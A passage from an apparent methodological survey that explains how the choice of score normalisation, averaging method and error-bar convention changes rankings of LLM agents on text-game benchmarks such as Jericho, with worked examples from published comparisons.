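This formula needs no maximum and is easy to read, since 0.5 means 50% better than the baseline. However, the result grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero. An agent with 50 points improves on a baseline of 10 by 400%, and on a baseline of 1 by 4,900%. With a baseline of zero the formula is undefined. In the APEX comparison, Static scored 0.0 in ZTUU, so no method has a percentage improvement over it there. Negative baselines reverse the sign: an agent that improved from −20 to −10 in Pong would get −50%.

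None of the baselines in 1GC-7RC is near zero, but their sizes still affect how much each task counts towards the average. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with an average improvement of 30.2%. It doubled the baseline's accuracy in image classification, from 34.3% to 69.0%, and that task accounts for 48% of its total improvement. Time-series forecasting, where it reduced the error by 2%, accounts for 1%.

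The result also depends on whether a task is scored by accuracy or error rate. In text classification, Opus 4.7 raised accuracy from 79.3% to 92.1%, a relative improvement of 16%, far less than in image classification. But it eliminated 62% of the baseline's errors in text and 53% in images, so text shows the larger improvement when both are scored by error rate. If the three tasks scored by accuracy used error rates instead, GPT 5.5 would overtake Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place, 38.7% to 37.8%.

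How failed runs are counted matters even more. Kampa and colleagues ran every agent five times per task, excluded runs without a valid result from the means, and listed success rates separately. Opus 4.7 failed once in image classification, Sonnet 4.6 failed twice in language modelling, and GPT 5.5 never failed. If each failure counted as no improvement over the baseline, which is generous to an agent that produced no usable model, Opus 4.7 would drop to 27.3% and GPT 5.5 would come first with 28.7%.

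### The best and worst method in the table

The scale for each game can also come from the scores of the methods being compared. The worst method gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between. Bellemare and colleagues call this inter-algorithm normalisation, but it is now better known as *min-max* scaling. It needs no outside information, and no game can produce a normalised score in the thousands.

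The drawback is that a score of 1 doesn't measure how well an agent played. In the Atari game Venture, BASS averaged 66 points and the other four learning agents 0, so BASS gets a 1.0, though Bellemare and colleagues note that it was nowhere near human performance. Min-max can also exaggerate tiny differences. In Tennis, all five agents averaged between −0.2 and −0.1, and min-max stretches that tenth of a point to the full range from 0 to 1.

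Min-max scaling gives APEX a perfect average of 1.00 in the APEX comparison, although it earned only 49.9% of the available points. Reflexion gets 0.35 and ACE 0.21, a much wider gap than the 24.2% and 22.4% they get from dividing by the maximum. Removing APEX from the table would raise Reflexion's average from 0.35 to 0.62, even though Reflexion's game scores would stay the same.

A newcomer can even reverse the order of two other methods. Suppose A and B play three games:

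| Method | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 60 |

With only two methods, the better one gets 1 and the other 0 in every game, so min-max merely counts wins. A gets 1, 1 and 0, an average of 0.67, and B gets 0.33. Now add a method C that scores 0 in all three games. The worst score is now 0 and the best is still 60, so every score is simply divided by 60:

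| Method | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

B now wins, 0.89 to 0.72. C is useless, but including its zeros makes the scores reflect that B lost the first two games narrowly and won the third by a wide margin. A researcher who can choose which agents to include could therefore determine the winner, even unintentionally.

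*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) uses min-max to compare ten language models on four data-science competitions, with time limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes. Raw results cannot be averaged because the competitions use different measures of quality, and lower values are better on some of them. Pinchuk takes the median of each model's runs, reverses the sign where lower is better, and applies min-max separately to each combination of competition and time limit. Each model's final score is the average of its best result in each competition.

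On a min-max scale, one weak model can compress the other models' scores. In a competition about bank customers, the best model reached 0.928 with the longest time limit and one model scored only 0.813, so any model at 0.920 would get at least 0.93 on the min-max scale. In another competition, many models finished within a few ten-thousandths of one another. Such differences look negligible if some other model did badly and enormous if none did. Pinchuk states that the scores are relative to the observed range, and also publishes results based on ranks.

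The median covers the first five successful runs. A later success replaces any run that produces no valid submission, so a model that fails half the time would score the same as a more reliable model whose successful runs are equally good. Pinchuk reports success rates separately and restricts the main tables to models with five successes in each of the twelve combinations. This keeps the comparison complete but leaves out any model that failed too often to qualify.

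### A game's own score history

Lou and colleagues divide by the maximum, but found that this does not make games equally easy to improve on. Their measure for a session of $K$ episodes, W-AUC, is a weighted version of the area under the learning curve. If $R(k)$ is the score in episode $k$,

$$\text{W-AUC} = \frac{1 \cdot R(1) + 2 \cdot R(2) + \dots + K \cdot R(K)}{(1 + 2 + \dots + K) \cdot R_{\max}}$$

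The last of six episodes therefore counts six times as much as the first, which favours agents that improve. In one session of Balances, Meta-TTL scored 10, 15, 15, 15, 20 and 25 points out of 51. The unweighted average is 0.33 of the maximum and the W-AUC is 0.37.

Meta-TTL trains its coach, a language model, by revising the coach's written instructions. In each round, the training program tests the current instructions and a proposed revision on the same validation games, then keeps the better version. If it averaged the W-AUC scores, the choice would depend largely on the Detective scores, because W-AUC varies much more in that game. Across the nine methods that Lou and colleagues compare, it ranges from 0.218 to 0.790 in Detective but only from 0.108 to 0.150 in Zork I.

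They therefore *standardise* the scores. For each game they keep a history of the scores from earlier rounds, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and convert a new score $s$ to $(s - \mu)/\sigma$. The *balanced improvement score* is the revision's standardised score minus that of the current instructions, averaged over the $G$ validation games. The mean $\mu$ cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

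$$\text{BIS} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \frac{s_g^{\text{new}} - s_g^{\text{current}}}{\sigma_g}$$

If the result is positive, the revision replaces the current instructions.

Suppose past scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 in one game and 0.02 in another. A revision gains 0.10 in the first game and loses 0.02 in the second, which raises the plain average by 0.04. Measured in standard deviations, it gains 0.5 and loses 1.0, so its balanced improvement score is −0.25 and the program rejects it.

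The balanced score suits selection because both versions face the same games and the same history in the same round, and only the sign of the result matters. It is harder to interpret as a published score. The history starts empty and grows by two scores per game each round, so the same improvement can get a different value in a later round, and another laboratory that tried other revisions would have a different history. Readers also can't convert 0.5 standard deviations back into points without knowing $\sigma$. Lou and colleagues therefore use the balanced score during training and report W-AUC and average scores in their results.

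Standardising also has a weakness as a way to choose between versions. If no version makes progress in a game, their scores differ mostly by chance and $\sigma$ is small. Dividing by $\sigma$ then gives those chance differences as much weight as real progress in other games.

### The scales side by side

| Scale | What it needs | What it keeps fixed | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random program | Average score of random play | Scores when rivals join or leave | Explodes where random play earns almost nothing |
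| Set of simple programs | Their lowest and highest averages | Scores when rivals join or leave | One game they cannot play dominates the average |
| Human score | A random and a human score per game | 100% as one particular player's level | A weak human reference inflates the result |
| World record | A dated list of records and long episodes | 100% as the best known human score | Short time limits make agents look worse |
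| Milestones | A list of steps, or data from human games | The value of each step, whatever points the game awards | Gives credit for reaching a step in a hopeless position |
| Improvement over a baseline | A positive baseline score | 0% as the baseline's level | Grows without bound as the baseline nears zero |
| Min-max | Results of all compared methods | The worst method at 0 and the best at 1 | A new rival can reverse the order of two others |
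| Own score history | Many earlier scores per game | One standard deviation as the unit in every game | Shifts as the history grows and can magnify luck |

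## Averaging over games

After scaling every game's scores to run from 0 to 1, researchers still have to combine them to compare agents. Most take the mean, giving every game equal weight. EvoTest's published results show how much the comparison can depend on that choice.

### EvoTest's lead, game by game

He et al. compared EvoTest with ten other methods on six Jericho games. The scores below are the average fraction of the maximum score earned over a whole session of repeated play. RAG looks up relevant snippets from earlier episodes, and Summary condenses the full history. TextGrad, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt rewrite only the agent's instructions. SFT and GRPO adjust the model's weights after each episode and run on Qwen3-32B, while all the others run on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

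| Method | Detective | Library | Zork I | Zork III | Balances | Temple | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.105 |
| Memory | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.127 |
| RAG | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Summary | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.252 |
| Reflexion | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.320 |
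| TextGrad | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.307 |
| Promptbreeder | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.337 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.340 |
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.233 |
| GRPO | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.297 |
| EvoTest | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.472 |

EvoTest averages 0.47 and the runner-up, EvoPrompt, averages 0.34, which He and colleagues describe as a 38% improvement. EvoTest leads by 0.29 in both Detective and Library, and by 0.04 to 0.08 in each of the other four games. In those four games, EvoTest averages 0.28 and EvoPrompt 0.23. Detective and Library account for 73% of the total lead, and for 71% when Claude Sonnet 4 replaces Gemini.

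EvoTest scored at least 0.77 in two games and at most 0.35 in the rest, so its mean of 0.47 doesn't resemble its score in any single game. In a new text adventure, it would probably earn less than half the points unless the game were as easy as Detective.

EvoTest has the highest score in every column, so any sensible average ranks it first. The size of its lead is much less certain. It beats the best rival by 0.29 in Detective, or about 104 points per episode, but beats Promptbreeder by only 0.01 in Temple, or about a third of a point.

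### The mean, the median and the middle half

The *median* is the middle score after sorting, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of games is even. EvoTest's six scores are 0.14, 0.31, 0.32, 0.35, 0.77 and 0.94, so its median is 0.335. EvoPrompt's is 0.285. Using the median instead of the mean reduces EvoTest's lead from 0.13 to 0.05, and its relative improvement from 38% to 18%.

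The median is unaffected by how high the top scores are, but also by how low the bottom ones are. If EvoTest had scored zero in both Zork I and Temple, its median would still be 0.335, while its mean would have dropped to 0.40. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) object to the median for this reason and because it takes many runs to measure precisely. They object to the mean because a few exceptional games can dominate it.

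They recommend the *interquartile mean* as a compromise. It pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With ten games and four runs each, it averages the middle 20 of the 40 scores. Pooling matters because a game's average can hide large differences between runs. For example, four runs at 0.5 have the same average as two complete successes and two complete failures.

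He and colleagues print only one average score per game, so we can calculate only a rough interquartile mean from the six averages. A quarter of six is one and a half, so we drop the lowest and highest scores and give the second-lowest and second-highest half weight. EvoTest gets 0.40 and EvoPrompt 0.31. This calculation discards all of Detective and half of Library, the two games that, He and colleagues report, only EvoTest won.

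The interquartile mean can also discard a rare success on a hard game. Suppose a suite has eight hard games with five runs each. Method A solves one game completely in all five runs and scores 0.05 in every other run. Method B scores 0.05 in all 40 runs. Dropping the top ten scores removes all of A's successes, so both methods have an interquartile mean of 0.05, although their means are 0.17 and 0.05. If the suite is meant to test whether any method can solve such games, the interquartile mean leaves out the relevant result.

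The case for dropping extremes is much stronger in Atari, where human-normalised scores have no upper limit. DreamerV2 and M-IQN, two of the methods Agarwal and colleagues examined, scored above 50 in James Bond, on a scale where 1 is human level. A score of 50 in one game adds 0.9 to a mean over 55 games, almost as much as reaching human level in the other 54. Dividing by the maximum score caps each game's score at 1, so one game out of six can add at most 0.17 to the mean, and a high score in it usually means the method played the game well.

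### Shortfalls, profiles and head-to-head chances

Sometimes the question is how far a method falls short of a target, and points beyond the target don't matter. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the *optimality gap* for this purpose. Let $z_{g,r}$ be the normalised score in run $r$ of game $g$, with $G$ games, $R$ runs per game and a target $\gamma$. The gap is the average shortfall:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{GR}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\max(0,\ \gamma - z_{g,r})$$

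A lower gap is better. Agarwal and colleagues normally set $\gamma = 1$, which is human level in Atari. If 1 is instead a game's maximum score, no run can exceed the target, so the gap is 1 minus the mean and adds no information. With a lower target of $\gamma = 0.5$, EvoTest's gap on the six games is 0.147 and EvoPrompt's is 0.185, a difference of less than 0.04. Most of EvoTest's advantage in Detective and Library lies above this target and no longer counts, so the comparison depends on the choice of target.

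A *performance profile* avoids picking one target by showing them all. It is a curve that gives, for every threshold $\tau$, the share of runs that scored more than $\tau$:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } z_{g,r} > \tau}{GR}$$

A higher curve is better. If we use the six game averages in place of individual runs, EvoTest scores above 0.25 in five games and EvoPrompt in four. Each scores above 0.4 in two games. EvoTest also scores above 0.7 in two games, but EvoPrompt does so in none. The other summaries can be read from the same curve. Its height is one half at the median of the pooled scores, and the area under it is the mean if no score is negative.

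If one method's curve is never below another's, the mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap can't rank the other method higher. EvoTest's curve is never below those of its ten rivals. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is rare in large suites, where curves usually cross. In their Atari comparison, IQN appears to do better than Rainbow above a threshold of 2 (twice human level) and worse below it. Which is better depends on whether a researcher cares more about very high scores in some games or adequate scores in more of them. Their ranking of eight methods also changed depending on whether they used the median, the interquartile mean or the optimality gap.

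The *probability of improvement* asks how likely method X is to beat method Y. On each game, it is the chance that a randomly chosen run of X scores higher than a randomly chosen run of Y, with ties usually counted as half. The overall figure averages these chances over the games:

$$P(X > Y) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} P(X_g > Y_g)$$

Suppose X scores 30, 40 and 50 in three runs of a game, and Y scores 35, 35 and 45. Pairing each of X's runs with each of Y's gives nine pairs. X's 30 wins none of its pairs, its 40 wins two and its 50 wins three, so X wins five of the nine, or 56%. Agarwal and colleagues applied this measure to Procgen, a suite of 16 arcade-style games. A method called UCB-DrAC was claimed to outperform an earlier one, PLR, but its chance of beating PLR was only 40–50%. The measure doesn't take into account the size of a win, so an improvement of 1% in every run of every game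 can score as highly as one of 100%.

### The geometric mean and its trouble with zeros

The *geometric mean* multiplies the $G$ scores together and takes the $G$-th root. Doubling the score in any one game multiplies the mean by the same factor, so going from 0.07 to 0.14 in Zork I raises it as much as going from 0.385 to 0.77 in Library. Dividing each game's scores by its maximum divides every method's geometric mean by the same number, so normalising does not change the ranking of methods.

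A single zero score makes the geometric mean zero. In the APEX comparison, Static and Memory both score zero in ZTUU, so each has a geometric mean of 0, the same as an agent that scored zero in every game. The mean can also be undefined when scores are negative, which some Jericho games allow.

A common fix for zero scores is to add a small constant to every score before taking the geometric mean. But the games give no basis for choosing the constant, and the choice can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose agent A scores 0 and 0.8 in two games, and agent B scores 0.1 in both. Adding 0.01 gives A a geometric mean of 0.09 and B 0.11, so B ranks higher. Adding 0.05 gives A 0.21 and B 0.15, so A ranks higher.

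No method in He and colleagues' table has a zero, so all five summaries work there:

| Method | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Gap to 0.5 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTest | 0.472 | 0.335 | 0.403 | 0.147 | 0.390 |
| EvoPrompt | 0.340 | 0.285 | 0.310 | 0.185 | 0.291 |
| Promptbreeder | 0.337 | 0.295 | 0.313 | 0.185 | 0.290 |
| Reflexion | 0.320 | 0.295 | 0.307 | 0.193 | 0.278 |
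| TextGrad | 0.307 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.212 | 0.260 |
| GRPO | 0.297 | 0.280 | 0.287 | 0.212 | 0.251 |

EvoPrompt ranks second by the mean, Promptbreeder ranks second by the interquartile mean, and Promptbreeder and Reflexion tie for second by the median. Some of these differences are smaller than the rounding in the original table, so the ranking for second place means little.

TextGrad scores higher than GRPO in four of the six games and has the higher mean, but GRPO has the higher median. Finding the medians means sorting each method's scores separately, so the comparison may be between one method's result in Balances and the other's in Zork III. GRPO's strong results in Balances and Temple fall in the middle of its sorted scores, which determine the median.

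### Every average has weights

A plain mean gives each game the same weight, so the result depends on which games the researchers included in the suite. If a suite contains three similar games, the skill they share counts three times, while any game the researchers left out has a weight of zero.

TALES has 122 tasks from five collections of games, and 54 of those tasks are Jericho games. Jericho therefore has 44% of the weight in an average over tasks, but only 20% if each collection counts equally. A model that solved every other task but scored nothing in Jericho would get 56% with the first method and 80% with the second. Weighting by task suits someone who regards each game as a separate test, but weighting by collection makes more sense if the games in a collection mostly test the same thing, because adding more of them shouldn't then change the overall score.

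Researchers can also weight games by difficulty. Li and colleagues tested several agents on the games in Learn2Play Bench to pick five "challenge games", which get triple weight. These games make up half of the total score, compared with a quarter under equal weights, so the easier majority has less influence on the result. However, the difficulty labels depend on which agents were tested, and games that are hard now may be easy for later agents.

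The weights are large enough to affect close comparisons. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, EvoTest beats Reflexion by 66.1 to 64.8 on the benchmark's Max measure, which averages the best episode score from each run. The challenge game Catnip makes up 10% of the total. EvoTest scores 54.7 on it and Reflexion 39.9, a difference that adds about 1.5 points in EvoTest's favour, more than its 1.3-point lead. Without Catnip, Reflexion would be ahead by 67.6 to 67.4.

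The suite also contains two kinds of game, and a different method leads on each. Ten games repeat exactly in every episode, and EvoTest leads on those by 61.3 to 55.5. The other ten keep the same hidden rules but change their characters, objects or layouts between episodes, and Reflexion leads on those by 75.5 to 71.7. The repeating games carry 53% of the weight because they include three of the five challenge games. If the changing games carried more than about 60%, Reflexion would lead overall. Someone who needs an agent for situations that never repeat exactly could reasonably give the changing games all the weight, and would then choose Reflexion.

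### Counting wins

A researcher can avoid averaging scores across games by counting how often a method comes first. *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EARN, a method that gives more credit to actions that lead to new high scores than to those that only repeat old ones. In the last four episodes of a session, EARN also replays its best stored route for as long as the game's situation matches. Sun and colleagues compared it with five other methods, all on the same language model, by average score over those four episodes, and report that it was best or tied for best in 31 of 33 settings.

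A setting is one task with one limit on the amount of play. The tasks are five Jericho games, five simulated science experiments from a text environment called ScienceWorld, and the survival game Crafter. Each appears with three different limits. Their tables break down as follows:

| Benchmark | Settings | Outright wins | Ties for first | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jericho | 15 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
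| ScienceWorld | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Crafter | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 23 | 8 | 2 |

About a quarter of the 31 are ties. Three of the ties come from a melting-point experiment in which EARN and at least one other method scored the full 100 every time, so no method could have won outright. In a plant-growing task, EARN tied with a method called JitRL at all three limits.

The 33 settings also cover only 11 tasks, each at three episode limits, so they are far from independent. A method that suits Detective is likely to do well in it whether it gets 30 episodes or 70. EARN won outright at all three limits in seven of the 11 tasks, which is still a strong result, but less overwhelming than 31 out of 33 sounds.

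The count also treats narrow and wide wins the same. In Deephome, with 30 episodes of 30 steps, EARN beat JitRL by 19.3 points to 19.0, out of a possible 300. In ZTUU, with 50 episodes of 50 steps, it scored 27.0 and its best rival 8.8. EARN's losses were narrow too. It lost by 19.5 to 20.0 in ZTUU at the highest limit on episodes and steps, and by 55.5 to 58.0 in a ScienceWorld task about supplying power. EARN's own score in ZTUU fell from 27.0 to 19.5 when it was allowed more episodes and more steps, so a gap of half a point there is weak evidence that either method is better.

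Unlike a count of games won, a mean of normalised scores reflects the size of each lead. Over the five Jericho games at the highest limit, EARN averages 43.6% of the maximum score and the runner-up, EvoTest, averages 33.3%. But 61% of that lead comes from Zork III, where EARN is ahead by 2.2 points out of a maximum of 7. The mean therefore depends on how much a point is worth in each game, a problem the count avoids.

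Counting wins is attractive mainly because it only compares scores within a setting, so Jericho points, ScienceWorld percentages and Crafter achievements can go into the same total without normalisation. Outliers also have little effect on the total. In Bellemare and colleagues' Atari comparison, for example, the learning agent LSH's enormous score in Zaxxon would have counted as one win out of 55.

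A count of first places depends on which other agents are compared, since adding another strong agent could reduce EARN's count without changing any of its scores. Head-to-head counts avoid this problem. Against JitRL alone, EARN won 30 settings and tied three. But head-to-head counts can form a cycle. Suppose A scores 3, 2 and 1 in three games, B scores 2, 1 and 3, and C scores 1, 3 and 2. Then A beats B in two games, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. The probability of improvement can form a cycle in the same way.

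A count of wins is also affected by any advantage built into the scores. EARN switches to replaying its best route in the four episodes that Sun and colleagues measure. They tested the effect of replay on two games, with 30 episodes of 30 steps. Without it, EARN's score fell from 20.8 to 12.0 in ZTUU and from 4.0 to 3.0 in Zork III. JitRL, the best rival, scored 6.3 and 2.5, so EARN would still have beaten it in both games, but by smaller margins.

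### One number or every game

Someone choosing one method for many games, or a program that automatically selects the better of two versions, needs a single number or at least a rule that produces a ranking. The equally weighted mean is the expected score in a game picked at random from the suite. The median describes a typical game, and a count of wins shows how often one method outscores another. Researchers who name their summary before running the experiment can't pick the most flattering one afterwards. With TextGrad and GRPO, the choice of summary alone would decide which ranks higher.

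The full table shows on which games a method is better and by how much. A reader who plans to use an agent on short, easy games can look at the columns for Detective and Library and expect a large benefit from EvoTest. On a long game like Zork I, EvoTest scores 0.14 and Summary, which only condenses the history, scores 0.12, so the more elaborate method gains little. A reader who disagrees with the weights can also recalculate the average, which is impossible when a paper prints only the final number.

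Agarwal and colleagues point out that per-game tables become overwhelming beyond a few tasks, and they recommend performance profiles instead. They also urge researchers to publish the results of every run. A profile shows the spread of scores but doesn't name the games, so a reader can't see from it that EvoTest's two highest scores come from Detective and Library. For a suite the size of TALES, it makes sense to put a mean and a profile in the main text and the full table in an appendix. A table of six games is short enough to include in the main text.

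## What the error bar measures

Every score in a table comes from a limited number of attempts, and another set of attempts would have given a different score. An *error bar* should show the size of that difference. Papers print it after the average, as in "73.0 ± 4.5", or draw it as a line or shaded band. To interpret it, readers need to know which quantity it shows and what the researchers repeated to get it. Papers on text games often omit at least one of these.

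### What can differ between two runs

Hausknecht and colleagues call most Jericho games deterministic, meaning that the same commands always lead to the same result. They mark Zork I, Zork III, Deephome, Pentari and ZTUU as games whose solution changes with the game's seed, but not Detective, Library, Temple, Balances or Ludicorp. They left the seed unset in their experiments, so the random games stayed random.

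A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks other words more often. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems*, present GLoW, an agent that returns to promising points in a game and explores from there. They run it at a temperature of 0.5, while Sun and colleagues run EARN at 0.8.

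The model's word choices alone can change a score greatly. In the APEX comparison by Li and colleagues, Static, which has no memory, played Detective, which isn't one of the random games. Its last five episodes averaged 70 points with a standard deviation of 54.8. Three episodes with 30 points and two with 130 would give these figures. A single command can end a game of Detective. Lou and colleagues reprint a set of instructions with warnings about a restaurant and an alley exit where the player dies on entering.

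Training adds more randomness. A network such as DRRN starts from random weights and learns from the actions it tries, so two networks trained on the same game end up playing differently. A method built on an already trained language model may still include a training stage. Lou and colleagues freeze the instructions of Meta-TTL's coach after training and test them in five runs. The spread of those runs shows how much the test results vary, but not how much the quality of the instructions would vary between training runs.

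Some suites also generate their games. In Learn2Play Bench, Li and colleagues use one fixed seed per game. Another seed would produce different layouts, characters or hidden rules. If the fixed version happens to suit one method, all three of that method's runs benefit, so readers can't detect the advantage from the spread between them.

Finally, a learning agent's score depends on what it happens to discover. Lou and colleagues describe a run of Balances in which the agent copied down a spell that gives animals wings. Meta-TTL's coach suggested casting it on a nearby horse. In the second episode, the horse carried the player across a chasm to a cave, which earned 5 points, and the coach kept this route in its instructions for later episodes. If the agent had overlooked the spell in the first episode, the later ones might all have scored lower.

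Fixing the game's seed removes only the randomness of the game itself. Even then, two players can have different luck in the same fight, because if one of them has made an extra move that used up a random number, that player's fight uses the next number in the sequence.

### Three bars from the same five scores

Suppose five runs of a method on Zork I end with 30, 30, 40, 50 and 50 points. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 10.

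The *standard error* estimates how far the mean of five runs typically lies from the true mean, the average over infinitely many runs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 4.5$$

A *confidence interval* extends the standard error to a range with a stated success rate. For a 95% interval from five runs, the usual multiplier is 2.78, and it grows as the number of runs falls:

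$$40 \pm 2.78 \times 4.47 = 40 \pm 12.4$$

If many researchers repeated the five-run experiment and each calculated a 95% interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true mean. This assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores roughly follow a bell curve.

```
Score                       30        40        50
Five runs                   oo         o        oo
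Standard deviation           |---------+---------|      40 ± 10.0
Standard error                     |---+---|            40 ± 4.5
95% confidence interval    |-----------+-----------|    40 ± 12.4
```

All three bars describe the same data, but the longest is almost three times as long as the shortest. Replacing 95% intervals with standard errors makes the results look far more precise without any new runs.

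Adding runs shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation, so with 100 runs and the same spread, the standard error would fall to 1 while the standard deviation would still be about 10. The standard deviation is more useful to someone who plans to use an agent once, because it shows how far a single run is likely to fall from the average. Judging which of two methods is better on average requires the standard error or the confidence interval.

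NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors, through a checklist they fill in, to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and under what assumptions, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. The conference also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a score above a game's maximum.

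*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for reporting the variation between runs as well as the uncertainty of the mean. Kim and Hwang's experiments show why both matter. When they removed the part of GLoW that compares several attempts from the same point in a game, the average in Zork I hardly changed, falling from 73.0 to 70.0, but the figure after the ± rose from 4.5 to 13.6. In Deephome, the average fell from 75.0 to 56.7 and the spread rose from 8.7 to 21.7. Three runs are too few to measure a spread well, but if the pattern is real, that part of GLoW makes the agent more reliable, and a table of means would leave out much of its benefit.

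### Why episodes of one run are not repeats

Suppose a learning agent plays three runs, and the researchers look at the last five episodes of each. In two runs it scores 40 in all five. In the third it has found a better route and scores 70 in all five. The overall mean is 50.

Treating the 15 episodes as 15 independent results gives a standard deviation of 14.6 and a standard error of 14.6 / √15 = 3.8. But the agent found the better route only once, in one of the three runs. The averages for the three runs are 40, 40 and 70, which give a standard deviation of 17.3 and a standard error of 17.3 / √3 = 10. Treating the episodes as independent therefore makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

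The general formula separates two kinds of variation. Let $\sigma_b$ be the standard deviation between the long-run averages of different runs, and $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation of episodes around their own run's average. If the episodes vary independently around that average, the squared standard error of the overall mean for $R$ runs of $E$ episodes is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R \cdot E}$$

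Running more episodes per run shrinks only the second term, so reducing the first term requires more runs. In the example, the episodes within each run are identical, so $\sigma_w$ is 0 and more episodes per run would add no information about the method's average.

APEX made discoveries of this kind in at least two games. In Pentari, it added "Open Chest" to its map of sub-goals, and its average score rose from 28 to 43. In Deephome, adding "Restore City Power" raised the average from 33 to 71. APEX stops proposing untried branches after episode 30, so its results from episodes 46 to 50 all depend on what it found or missed much earlier in the run.

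A small spread between late episodes can be a sign that the agent has stopped exploring. Reflexion's last five episodes have a standard deviation of zero in Zork III, Pentari and ZTUU, with averages of 3, 10 and 5 points. Li and colleagues describe how Reflexion settles into a routine that works and then stops looking for a better one. Another run might settle into a different routine with a different score, and the standard deviation within one run doesn't measure that variation.

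Episodes can count as separate repeats when the agent carries nothing over between them. Each of Static's 50 episodes starts from scratch, so all 50 could go into its average. Using only the last five discards 90% of the data on Static but keeps the calculation the same for every method.

### What six papers report

| Source | Repeats per game | Score reported | Spread shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and colleagues (Jericho) | 5 training runs | Mean of the last 100 episodes | Standard deviation around learning curves, none in the score table |
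| Kim and Hwang (GLoW) | 3 seeds | Best score reached | Standard deviation in the text, standard error in the table's caption |
| Lou and colleagues (Meta-TTL) | 5 runs of 6 episodes | Mean and weighted mean of all episodes | Standard error around learning curves, none in the score tables |
| Li and colleagues (Learn2Play Bench) | 3 runs of 5 or 10 episodes | Best score, mean and two measures of improvement | None in the main results table |
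| Li and colleagues (APEX) | No repeats named | Mean of the last 5 episodes | Standard deviation, in an appendix |
| Sun and colleagues (EARN) | No repeats named | Mean of the last 4 episodes | None in the main results tables |

For the same five results, the shaded band in the Jericho paper would be √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as the one in the Meta-TTL paper, even though the bands look alike and both come from five runs.

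Kim and Hwang contradict themselves about what follows their ± signs, but we can work out from their figures that it is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$. IGE, an earlier agent that also returns to saved points in a game, scores 44.3 ± 0.5 in Zork I. Three whole-number scores can average 44.3 with so little spread only if they are 44, 44 and 45. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.47 when dividing by $n$ and 0.58 when dividing by $n-1$, and their standard error is 0.33. Only 0.47 rounds to the printed 0.5.

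The mislabelling matters most where results vary widely. For GLoW in the game Enchanter, Kim and Hwang report 61.7 ± 20.1. If 20.1 is a standard deviation calculated by dividing by $n$, the usual formula, which divides by $n-1$, would give 24.6. A reader who believed the caption would take 20.1 as a standard error and infer a standard deviation of 34.8.

The APEX appendix labels its bars as standard deviations calculated with $n-1$, but each bar seems to cover only the last five episodes of a single run. Li and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and all 54 averages in their Jericho table are multiples of 0.2, as averages of five whole numbers must be. Averages over several runs would probably include other decimals. In Deephome, APEX scored 103.4 ± 0.9. The 0.9 means that APEX scored almost the same in five consecutive episodes, but it doesn't measure how often a new run would find "Restore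 City Power", a discovery that raised the average by 38 points.

EARN's results have the same limitation. All 90 averages in the Jericho table of Sun and colleagues end in .0, .3, .5 or .8, as averages of four whole numbers do when rounded to one decimal place. This again suggests one run per result. With 50 episodes of 50 steps, EARN's last four scores are identical in all five games, so their standard deviation would be zero. EARN is designed to produce this consistency. In those episodes, it copied an average of 79% of its commands from a stored route.

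Single runs also make it hard to interpret tests of a method's settings. Sun and colleagues tried four values of a setting that controls how their method combines two kinds of credit for past actions. In ZTUU, values of 0, 0.5, 0.85 and 1 gave 16.0, 12.0, 20.8 and 16.8 points. The default, 0.85, scored highest, but with only one run per value, chance could easily produce the same pattern.

### The best of many attempts

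For each run, Kim and Hwang report the highest score the agent reached at any time. A best score can only stay the same or rise as an agent makes more attempts, even if the agent learns nothing.

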